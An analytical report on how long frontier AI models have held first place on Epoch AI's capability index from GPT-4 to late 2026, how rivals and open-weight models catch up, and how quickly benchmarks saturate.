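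Google released its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, 236 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon both followed within about five weeks. On a Google slide reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Neon scores 61 on the Artificial Analysis index and Carbon scores 60, although Google recommends Carbon for the hardest projects and charges a third more for it.

Meta went a year without releasing a flagship model after Llama 4, then started a new line with Muse Spark in April 2026 and had released three updates by early September. Fortune reported that Muse Spark 1.3 passed all of Google's models on the Artificial Analysis index. No Meta model has been first on Epoch's index. Llama 3.1 405B came closest in July 2024, when it was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

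### How long each model stayed first

Most of these releases never reached first place on anything. In July 2026, Epoch AI published a study of the ones that did. It used more than 50 benchmarks to estimate capability scores for 168 models released since January 2023, then picked out every model that scored higher than all earlier ones. A model's lead is the number of days between its release and that of the next such model. The study begins with GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, because Epoch has too little data on earlier models to score them well.

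GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini with 96, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84 and GPT-5 with 61. Epoch counts 17 leaders after GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

Epoch's study gives durations only for the six longest leads. The others can be worked out from a list of record holders that Epoch AI compiled from its data of 1 September 2026:

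| Model | Company | First from | Points above previous record | Days first | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | | 352 | Anthropic |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 0.3 | 40 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 1.1 | 34 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 1.2 | 38 | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 1.2 | 84 | OpenAI |
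| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 6.6 | 96 | OpenAI |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 6.0 | 98 | Google |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 Mar 2025 | 2.0 | 22 | OpenAI |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 2.4 | 55 | OpenAI |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 0.5 | 58 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 2.5 | 61 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 0.3 | 42 | Google |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 2.8 | 23 | OpenAI |
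| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 2.0 | 56 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 1.2 | 28 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 2.3 | 49 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 3.2 | 47 | Anthropic |

The table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025 because Epoch's figure of 98 days in first place for o1 implies that date, but the list gives 31 March. Using the later date would give o1 six more days in first place and Gemini six fewer.

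The 16 leads after GPT-4's lasted a median of 48 days and a mean of 52. Thirteen lasted at least 30 days, four at least 60 and two at least 90. On a day picked at random between the end of February 2024 and early June 2026, the leader had an average of 31 days left at the top, a figure more useful to a forecaster than the full length of a lead.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 led for so long either because it was an outlier that rivals needed a year to match or because competition has become much fiercer since. Epoch's scores at least partly support the first explanation. When GPT-4 came out, it scored more than 16 points above the best earlier model in the data, Meta's LLaMA-65B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 would have been closer, but the first version Epoch scores was still 13 points behind. No later leader has started more than seven points above the previous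 record. When Claude 3 Opus finally took first place, it led by a third of a point.

Leads have not kept getting shorter as releases have sped up. Six models set a new record in 2024, seven in 2025, and seven so far in 2026, while the number of flagships tripled. Most of the additional releases come from companies catching up or improving a second or third model line that was not at the frontier to begin with.

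### How much the seven weeks depend on Epoch's method

Epoch's study has no significance threshold, so a model takes first place even if it scores only slightly higher than the old leader, as several did. Every leader's 90% range overlaps with that of the model it replaced, except for o1-mini and o1, the first reasoning models to lead.

Epoch expects that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. Requiring a gain of at least one point is a simple way to check this. GPT-4 then leads for 392 days, because Claude 3 Opus no longer counts. o3's lead grows to 113 days and GPT-5's to 103, because o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro don't count either. This rule also seems fairer, since most people would regard GPT-5 Pro as GPT-5 with more compute. The median of the completed leads rises only from 48 days to about 52, so the seven-week figure is more robust than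 any of the individual durations.

Refitting matters more for particular cases. By July it had put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5, but in the September data it put Claude Fable 5 back ahead, 162.5 to 161.7. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead either ended after 47 days or was still running in July, depending on the version of the data.

Epoch also dates a model's lead from its release day, although the score isn't known until later. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and ProPakistani (2026) reproduced a post from 16 June that announced the new record. A week's delay is a noticeable part of a seven-week lead. Anyone betting on the leader in real time would have learned of some leads late, and the shortest ones might have been half over by then.

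The choice of release date has a larger effect. Epoch dates o1 from 17 December 2024, when OpenAI opened it to developers, although ChatGPT users had had it since 5 December. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December but didn't release it to customers until 16 April 2025. If Epoch had dated o3 from the presentation, o1 would have led for three days instead of 98 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led, assuming the model OpenAI showed in December was as good as the one it released in April. Release dates are still the better choice for most purposes, because customers can't use a model before its release, but they can be off by months for judging which company had the most advanced technology at a given time.

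### Leads by company

The Decoder wrote that the lead had changed hands 17 times since GPT-4. But in eight of those 17 changes it went from one OpenAI model to another. From September 2024, when o1-mini took first place, to June 2026, there were 12 changes, and OpenAI replaced its own model in seven of them. Merging consecutive leads by the same company gives a very different picture:

| Company | First from | Until | Days | Models |
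|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 25 Mar 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 9 Jun 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

OpenAI was first on 590 of these 635 days, or 93% of the time. Each of its three runs lasted about six or seven months, but none of its models led for 100 days. Google took the lead twice and held it for about three weeks each time.

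OpenAI's leads lasted for months, but that does not hold for company leads in general. Going back to February 2024 adds three earlier runs, of 40 days for Anthropic, 72 for OpenAI and 84 for Anthropic, and the median of all eight is 78 days. On a random day in that period, the leading company would stay in front for about 79 more days on average, compared with 31 for the leading model. Betting on a model's maker is therefore usually better than betting on the model, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because there are only eight runs and the long ones all come from one company.

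Five of the 12 leaders in this period are OpenAI's Pro versions, and some companies don't sell an equivalent. Leaving the Pro versions out doesn't change any of the dates on which one company passed another, but it does narrow the margins. Without GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI would still have retaken first place from Google in December 2025 with the ordinary GPT-5.2, but by only a quarter of a point.

OpenAI's last run in the lead was also less secure than the table suggests. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the data behind Epoch's July study, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 on the index, above the existing record of 154.7, and OpenAI stayed in front only because GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9. In the September data, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a tenth of a point below the old record. If OpenAI had released its model a few weeks later, Anthropic would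 have led that February in the July data but not in the September data.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners for finding and fixing software flaws. Epoch's list of record holders doesn't include it. On Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, Mantell and Stewart reported a score of 165 for Claude Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month. Some scores on that index rest on only a few tests, and a model that leads in cybersecurity may not lead in other areas. But Anthropic may well have had the strongest model for some weeks before 9 June, while OpenAI had the strongest one that anyone could buy.

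Claude Fable 5 ended OpenAI's run in first place. ProPakistani described this as Anthropic's first lead on the index in over a year. By Epoch's dates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost first place almost 21 months earlier.

### Arena's 35 days and other counts

Smith (2026) describes Arena's analysis of every model that had led its public leaderboard since mid-2023. The average leader held first place for about 35 days, dropped out of the top five within five months and left the top ten after around seven months. By the time of the analysis, o1 had fallen to 56th and Claude 3 Opus to 139th.

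Epoch's mean of 52 days is about 50% longer than Arena's figure. The two may differ because they cover different periods and measure different things. Arena's ratings also change with every batch of votes, and its top models are often only a few points apart, which presumably makes the lead change more often. After losing first place, models seem to fall down the rankings at a similar pace on both. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 fell out of the top five after 132 days (a little over four months), when Google released Gemini 3 Flash, and out of the top ten after 196 days (a little over six months).

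The investor Tunguz (2026) estimates in *The AI Colander* that the average frontier model stays first for 41 days. Tunguz concludes that customers gain negotiating leverage that often, because start-ups build on whichever model is leading that month and switch the next. All these estimates fall between five and eight weeks, which is fairly close given that the measures often rank different models first. Smith expects models to stay first for even less time, but Epoch's data on record holders do not support this so far.

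The count by company depends more on the choice of index. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on the Artificial Analysis index, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead*. On Epoch's index it was fourth, behind two OpenAI models and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's 180 days in first place on Epoch's index therefore include a period when Google led the Artificial Analysis index.

### From June to December 2026

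Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June, and no model passed it all summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 two weeks later both ended up within 1.5 points of it. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 was first for 84 days, as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 probably took the lead on 1 September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scores two points higher in Lee's figures, passed it on 3 September. This two-day lead is the shortest in the sequence, and it is visible only in hindsight because nobody had scored either model by 3 September.

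By 23 October, the top five models on the index came from three companies and were within three points of each other, or about 11 weeks of progress at the recent rate. Mantell and Stewart listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Google had not been so close to the front since Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon's release date depends on whether early access counts, because partners had been using it since 30 September, almost two weeks before the public could.

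A tie like the one between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit Epoch's way of counting leads. With unrounded scores, one of the two would be ahead by a fraction of a point, and under the study's rules, whether GPT-6 Astra's lead had ended would depend on that fraction. It makes more sense to say that GPT-6 Astra was first or joint first for 67 days, until 9 November.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a score of 174 for it in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, five points above the October tie. If later refits leave the gap intact, this is the largest step since o1 in December 2024. In 2025, a margin of that size would have kept a model ahead for several months, but Anthropic had a clear lead for only about a week. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, and Hong named it and Claude Fable 5.2 as the two models at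 the top of the index.

Anthropic took first place from OpenAI in June and held it for 86 days. OpenAI regained it in September and held it for 67 days, until Anthropic took it back in November. Both leads were much shorter than OpenAI's earlier ones, which lasted about six months each.

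## Why do rivals catch up, and what sets how long it takes?

A company usually takes the lead by training a larger model, finding a better training method or getting new chips before its rivals do. Rivals catch up because some already have competing models in training, and those further behind can copy the method or wait until a model with the same ability is cheaper to build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now tend to catch one another within weeks. Makers of open-weight models take between two and ten months to catch up, depending on the model and how the gap is measured.

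### What puts a company ahead

GPT-4 is the clearest case of a lead built on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. That is 26 times the estimate for Meta's Llama 2-70B, which came out four months later, and about eight times a more speculative figure for GPT-3.5.

More compute doesn't guarantee a lead, though. xAI trained Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times the estimate for GPT-5. Grok 4 scored 147 on the ECI, and GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150. Both compute estimates are rough, but their ratio would have to be off by more than a factor of seven for GPT-5 to have used more compute.

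A new training method can improve a model more than a larger training run can. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, yet in Epoch AI's data it scored only one point higher than o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released five months earlier.

It is harder to show that a company led because it got its chips first. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Every model that topped the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI. Greater access to chips could help explain the American lead, but American companies also had more money and an earlier start. There is almost no evidence either way for leads among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the companies rarely reveal which chips they used for each model or when the chips arrived.

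### How rivals close the gap

Rivals often catch up quickly because their next model is already in training when the lead begins. Pretraining alone takes weeks or months, so OpenAI can't have started GPT-6.2 Astra in response to Claude Fable 5.2, which came out about a week earlier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, which they treat as the model behind Claude Fable 5, in mid-February 2026. If they are right, Anthropic had finished training that model about two months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which Claude Fable 5 later passed. Companies seldom publish when they finish training a model, but the timing of releases alone makes overlapping training the best-supported explanation for quick changes in which model leads.

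Companies without a competing model in progress can copy the method. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes a research advance and releases a model based on it, and the others then work out what it did and reproduce it. Sometimes a company publishes its method, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025 when it released the weights of its reasoning model R1 with a paper on how it had trained the model. It's hard to measure how much time this saved other companies, since they don't say which of their ideas came from a rival's paper.

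Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Several researchers left Meta to start the French company Mistral, and in December 2023 its Mixtral 8x7B scored more than four points above Meta's Llama 2-70B on the ECI. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 was almost 12 points behind the best model. That summer Meta set up a new lab and hired researchers from its competitors, and a year after Llama 4 its Muse Spark was six points behind. Both cases are suggestive at best, because Mistral's founders may simply have been very good and Meta was also spending heavily on chips.

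Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's finished model. The follower sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. DeepSeek showed that this works by using R1's answers to train much smaller reasoning models. It is less clear how much Chinese companies owe to distilling American models. Cloutier and colleagues mention distillation as a reason nothing stays secret but don't estimate how much time it saves, and companies that distill a rival's model have little reason to say so. OpenAI made distillation harder by showing users only summaries of o1's reasoning. A follower also can't start until it has access to the leader's model, so distillation can't explain a rival model that appears a week after the leader's.

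Finally, building the same ability takes less compute over time. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained R1 with a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and R1 scored more than 13 points higher, 22 months later. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of GPT-5's compute and came within two points of it in under six months. Prices for customers have also fallen. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, cites research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. The compute figures probably overstate the followers' efficiency. They cover only the final training run, and if a follower trained on a leader's answers, part of its saving came from the leader's spending.

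### How reasoning models spread after o1

OpenAI's rivals had some warning before it released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Cloutier and colleagues point to an earlier OpenAI paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and to OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for AI systems that play poker. They write that by the middle of 2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models work longer on each question.

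The table gives the first model from each company to beat o1-preview's score of 135.8, using Epoch AI's data of September 2026.

| Company | Model | Released | Days after o1-preview | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 Jan 2025 | 131 | 136.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |
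| xAI | Grok 3 | 9 Apr 2025 | 209 | 139.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 28 Apr 2025 | 228 | 139.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 Apr 2026 | 573 | 152.6 |

The date for Grok 3 is when developers got access. xAI had presented the model on 17 February, 158 days after o1-preview.

DeepSeek's and Google's models came out one day apart, so neither company could have waited for the other's release. Anthropic followed five weeks after R1, which was probably too soon for DeepSeek's paper to have mattered much. It seems more likely that all three had their own reasoning projects and learned from o1 that the approach was worth spending a lot more money on. Alibaba had three months with R1's weights and paper and may have learned more from them.

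Meta is the exception. Its Llama 4 still scored below o1-preview in April 2025, even though Meta could read the same papers as its rivals and had plenty of chips, so knowing the method and being able to afford it evidently isn't enough to catch up.

OpenAI's full o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it after 98 days. Open-weight models took much longer. The first to pass o1 was Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3, after 220 days, and none passed o3 until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, after 286 days. R1 had needed only 130 days to pass o1-preview. Perhaps the first gains from reasoning were easy to get for anyone with a good base model, and later ones took more computing power and data.

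### A simple formula for how long a lead lasts

If the frontier rises by g points a year and a new model arrives J points above it, the frontier as a whole takes J/g years to reach the new model's level.

In the data behind Epoch AI's study of leads, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a step of 3.4 points. At 15 points a year, roughly the recent rate of progress, the formula gives:

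J/g = 3.4 / 15 = 0.227 years, or about 83 days

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and the formula estimates that rivals would catch up after 83 days, in mid-July. Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days in Epoch's September data, but not in the July data. The difference matters a lot because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both fell just short of GPT-5.5 Pro that summer. Without Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro would have stayed first for 131 days, until Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. The estimate lies between 47 and 131 days, and a fraction of a point determines which of the two it should be compared with.

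The calculation also wrongly measures the step from GPT-5.4 Pro, which was already seven weeks old when GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and progress elsewhere had continued in that time. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 160.1 on 23 April, 1.6 points below Epoch's September score for GPT-5.5 Pro. At 15 points a year, a 1.6-point gap takes 39 days to close, which is close to 47. But this is a weak test, because Epoch fitted the line partly to GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

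The formula clearly isn't a good way to predict a particular lead. When applied to all 12 models that led the ECI from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, using each model's margin over the previous record, it has a median error of about four weeks. It comes within eight days for five of them, including GPT-5, where it is almost exactly right. Guessing seven weeks every time gives a median error of 11 days, though this comparison is a little unfair to the formula because the seven-week figure comes from much the same data.

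Leads are short partly because several rivals are now about equally strong, and any one of them can end a lead by passing the leader. Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points above the previous record, which should have kept it ahead for four months, but GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it after about a week.

Progress also comes in jumps. GPT-5 Pro beat the record by only 0.3 points, so the formula predicts one week in first place. It stayed there for six because no company released a better model sooner. The formula also leaves out models that companies have finished but not released. A rival may already have a better one waiting, as Anthropic apparently did in April 2026.

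The formula is more useful for converting a gap in points into a gap in time. At 15 points a year, a group of models that is eight points behind another is a little over six months behind.

### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service or its partners. Epoch AI measures the gap with the ECI. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, measures it separately on each of 17 benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

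| Comparison | Period | Average or current lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, ECI | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, ECI | Jan to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, nine public benchmarks | spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, eight private benchmarks | spring 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity ECI | Oct 2026 | 6–7 months |
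| Open-weight behind closed, Progress Index | 3 Dec 2026 | 3 months |
| Chinese behind American, ECI | 2023 to Dec 2025 | 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure rests on a generous definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was eight points, which also comes to six or seven months of progress, so six is probably closer to what most people mean by "behind". Epoch's October 2025 estimate shows the same mismatch, with a lag of three months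 but a gap of about seven points.

The forum post measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For most benchmarks, it sets thresholds five percentage points apart and counts the time between a closed model first crossing each one and an open-weight model doing so. Open-weight models look much worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, probably because some developers tune their models to the public ones. But the lag measured on private benchmarks may be overstated. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make them perform slightly worse, and OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests.

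Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when its score matched the one Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Any figure therefore depends on the date of measurement. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

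Measured lags can be longer than the excitement around individual releases suggests. In July 2026, analysts said that Kimi K3 could cut the American lead to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), but by Raschka's measure it was more than three months behind when Moonshot released its weights. Dborin, in *Prediction*, forecast that an open-weight model would match the frontier on 3 December 2026, a date for which Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

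Artificial Analysis' main index is less suitable for tracking the gap. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model was three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By 4 December it was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). New closed models and the October change of tests both contributed to the increase.

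The best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart give it 160 points on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. The two leading closed models had reached 171.

Epoch AI measured the gap between China and the United States by comparing each country's best model day by day, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. China's lag ranged from four to 14 months, peaking in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is largely the same gap as the one between open-weight and closed models. It is longer partly because the test is stricter, and partly because Meta, a US company, had the best open-weight model for some of 2024. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months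 behind, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### Does each catch-up take half as long as the last?

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era they chose benchmarks that people cared about at the time and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model. They conclude that the time has halved with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent".

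The next table compares their results with how long the same catch-up took on the ECI, using Epoch AI's September data. Brackets show the model that caught up. The time in the first row starts in March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

| Closed model | SemiAnalysis benchmarks | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 months (Llama 3.1 405B) | 5 months (Llama 2-70B) |
| o1-preview | 8.5 months (R1, May 2025 version) | 4.3 months (R1) |
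| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months (Kimi K2.6) | 4.8 months (Kimi K2.6) |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 months (GLM-5.2) | 7 months (Kimi K3) |

Even SemiAnalysis's figures show a halving only at the first step. At the second, the figure falls by 44% if the agent era starts with Claude Opus 4.5, or by 29% if it starts with GPT-5.2. The ECI shows no fall.

The results differ most for Llama 2-70B, which scored 40 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 76 on SemiAnalysis's four benchmarks but slightly higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ECI. Two of the four benchmarks test mathematics and programming, where Llama 2 was weak. Cloutier and colleagues have a reasonable argument for changing benchmarks between eras, since old tests saturate and stop mattering. But changing them makes the result depend on which tests they picked.

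The measured lag also depends on the starting model. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts see it as the first really reliable agent, but GPT-5 had reached the same level on the ECI three and a half months earlier. Kimi K2.6 caught up 4.8 months after Claude Opus 4.5, which was more than eight months after GPT-5.

Open-weight models caught up faster at one point, taking 497 days to pass GPT-4 on the ECI and 130 to pass o1-preview. Since then there has been no steady trend. The nine record-holders from o1 to GPT-5.3 Codex stayed ahead of open-weight models for a median of 220 days. The longest leads were in mid-2025, and GPT-5.3 Codex had a shorter one of 161 days. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and then grew, on both public and private benchmarks. It doesn't cover Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which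 may have started to shrink the gap again. But three eras give only two intervals to compare, which is too few to conclude that the next one will be half as long.

A rival can also match a model's score without quite catching up. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's current benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work.

### Could leads get longer again?

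The simplest argument that rivals could stop catching up is about chips. If the United States has received seven times as much computing power as China, and training runs and experiments keep growing, Chinese companies should eventually be unable to keep up. So far this hasn't happened. Lambert, who has written about open-weight models for years, was surprised that the best closed models' lead had not grown with their compute advantage, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. A large part of the explanation is probably that the compute needed to reach a given level keeps falling. A follower can therefore reach last year's level with a fraction of last year's compute, although this doesn't help it get in front.

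American export controls are meant to widen the gap in chips between American and Chinese companies, but some chips still get through. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Stewart also cites research that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, so stricter enforcement could still slow Chinese companies considerably.

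Companies may also keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Rivals then can't distill the model, and outsiders can't measure its lead. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that their figures may therefore understate the true gap. Among the top companies, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the figures show, because a rival may be holding back a model that is just as good.

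AI-assisted research could give a leader an advantage that grows. Suppose the leading company uses its models to speed up its research and improves by 20 points a year, while a rival improves by 14. If the leader starts five points ahead, the rival is about four months behind at its own pace. A year later the gap is 11 points, or more than nine months.

That outcome requires the faster research to stay inside one company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have strong models to do research with, and once a company releases a model, its competitors can generally pay to use it. The one big acceleration so far didn't leave followers far behind. Epoch AI finds that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. In 2026, open-weight models were still only about four months behind on Epoch's measure. The case for that outcome is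 much stronger if the leader does its research with a model that nobody else can use.

Closed companies' users are another advantage that is difficult to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could train their models continuously on customer feedback, and calls this the first clear technical area in which they could dominate. A company that only publishes weights sees much less of what people do with its model. Moonshot and DeepSeek also run their own services, so they would still get some of this feedback.

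Most of these arguments concern the gap between the leading American companies and everyone else, where a longer lag is quite plausible. They give less reason to expect a long lead for any one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have many chips, unreleased models and millions of users. To hold a long lead, one of them would need something the other two couldn't reproduce within a few months. Reasoning models were the last advantage of that kind, and Google took first place from OpenAI 194 days after o1-preview's release.

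## What happens to benchmarks when a stronger model arrives?

A stronger model usually raises the top score on a benchmark, and each rise leaves less room for the next. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Evaluators then switch to harder tests, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. A new top score isn't always evidence of a better model, because it can have other causes, such as test questions in the training data.

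### Why scores rise slowly, then fast, then hardly at all

In the ECI formula, a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises. When a model is much too weak for a test, a gain in capability barely raises its score, because nearly all the questions are still too hard. In the middle of the curve, the same gain lets the model solve many more questions. Near the top, the gain again adds little to the score, because only the hardest questions are left.

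Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from a few examples, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Model's ECI score | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1% | 16% |
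| 135 | 10% | 30% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 155 | 88% | 68% |
| 165 | 98% | 83% |
| 175 | 99.8% | 91% |

As a model's capability score goes from 135 to 155, its ARC-AGI score rises by 78 percentage points, but over the next 20 points of capability the gain is less than 12.

The slope depends partly on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off in writing a 1,000-question test. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very precise, but only for models near that level. If their difficulty varies widely, the test works for many more models but has only a few questions suited to each one, so the results are noisier.

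### Calculating a benchmark's useful life

Suppose a benchmark is useful while the best models score between 10% and 90% on it. In the ECI formula, a score of 10% means that slope × (capability − difficulty) is −2.2, and a score of 90% means that it is +2.2. The capability range between the two is therefore 4.4 divided by the slope, and the frontier crosses it in:

useful life in years = 4.4 / (slope × yearly growth of the frontier)

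For ARC-AGI, the range is 4.4 / 0.21, or about 21 ECI points. Epoch AI puts growth since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year, so the benchmark's useful life is 21 / 14 = 1.5 years. WeirdML's range is 55 points, so its useful life is almost four years.

ARC-AGI's range runs from 135 to 156 on the ECI. OpenAI's o1-mini took the record past 135 in September 2024, and GPT-5.4 Pro was above 156 in March 2026, about 18 months later. That is close to what Epoch AI's growth rate predicts, but it is weak evidence for the rate because Epoch AI measured it over much the same period.

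A benchmark's useful life can start long after its release, or before it. ARC-AGI came out in 2019, and by the formula the best models scored below 10% for about five years. If the best model already scores 50% on the day a test comes out, half of the test's useful life is gone.

Faster progress shortens the useful life of every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that frontier models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before April 2024 and have gained about 15 a year since. At the earlier rate, ARC-AGI would have lasted 2.6 years. The current rate may be even higher than 15 points a year, since Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

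The calculation is less reliable for new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the ECI, says that Epoch AI probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. Few models do well on them yet, so most of the data comes from the flat bottom of the curve. A forecaster who relies on those estimates will expect the benchmarks to last longer than they do.

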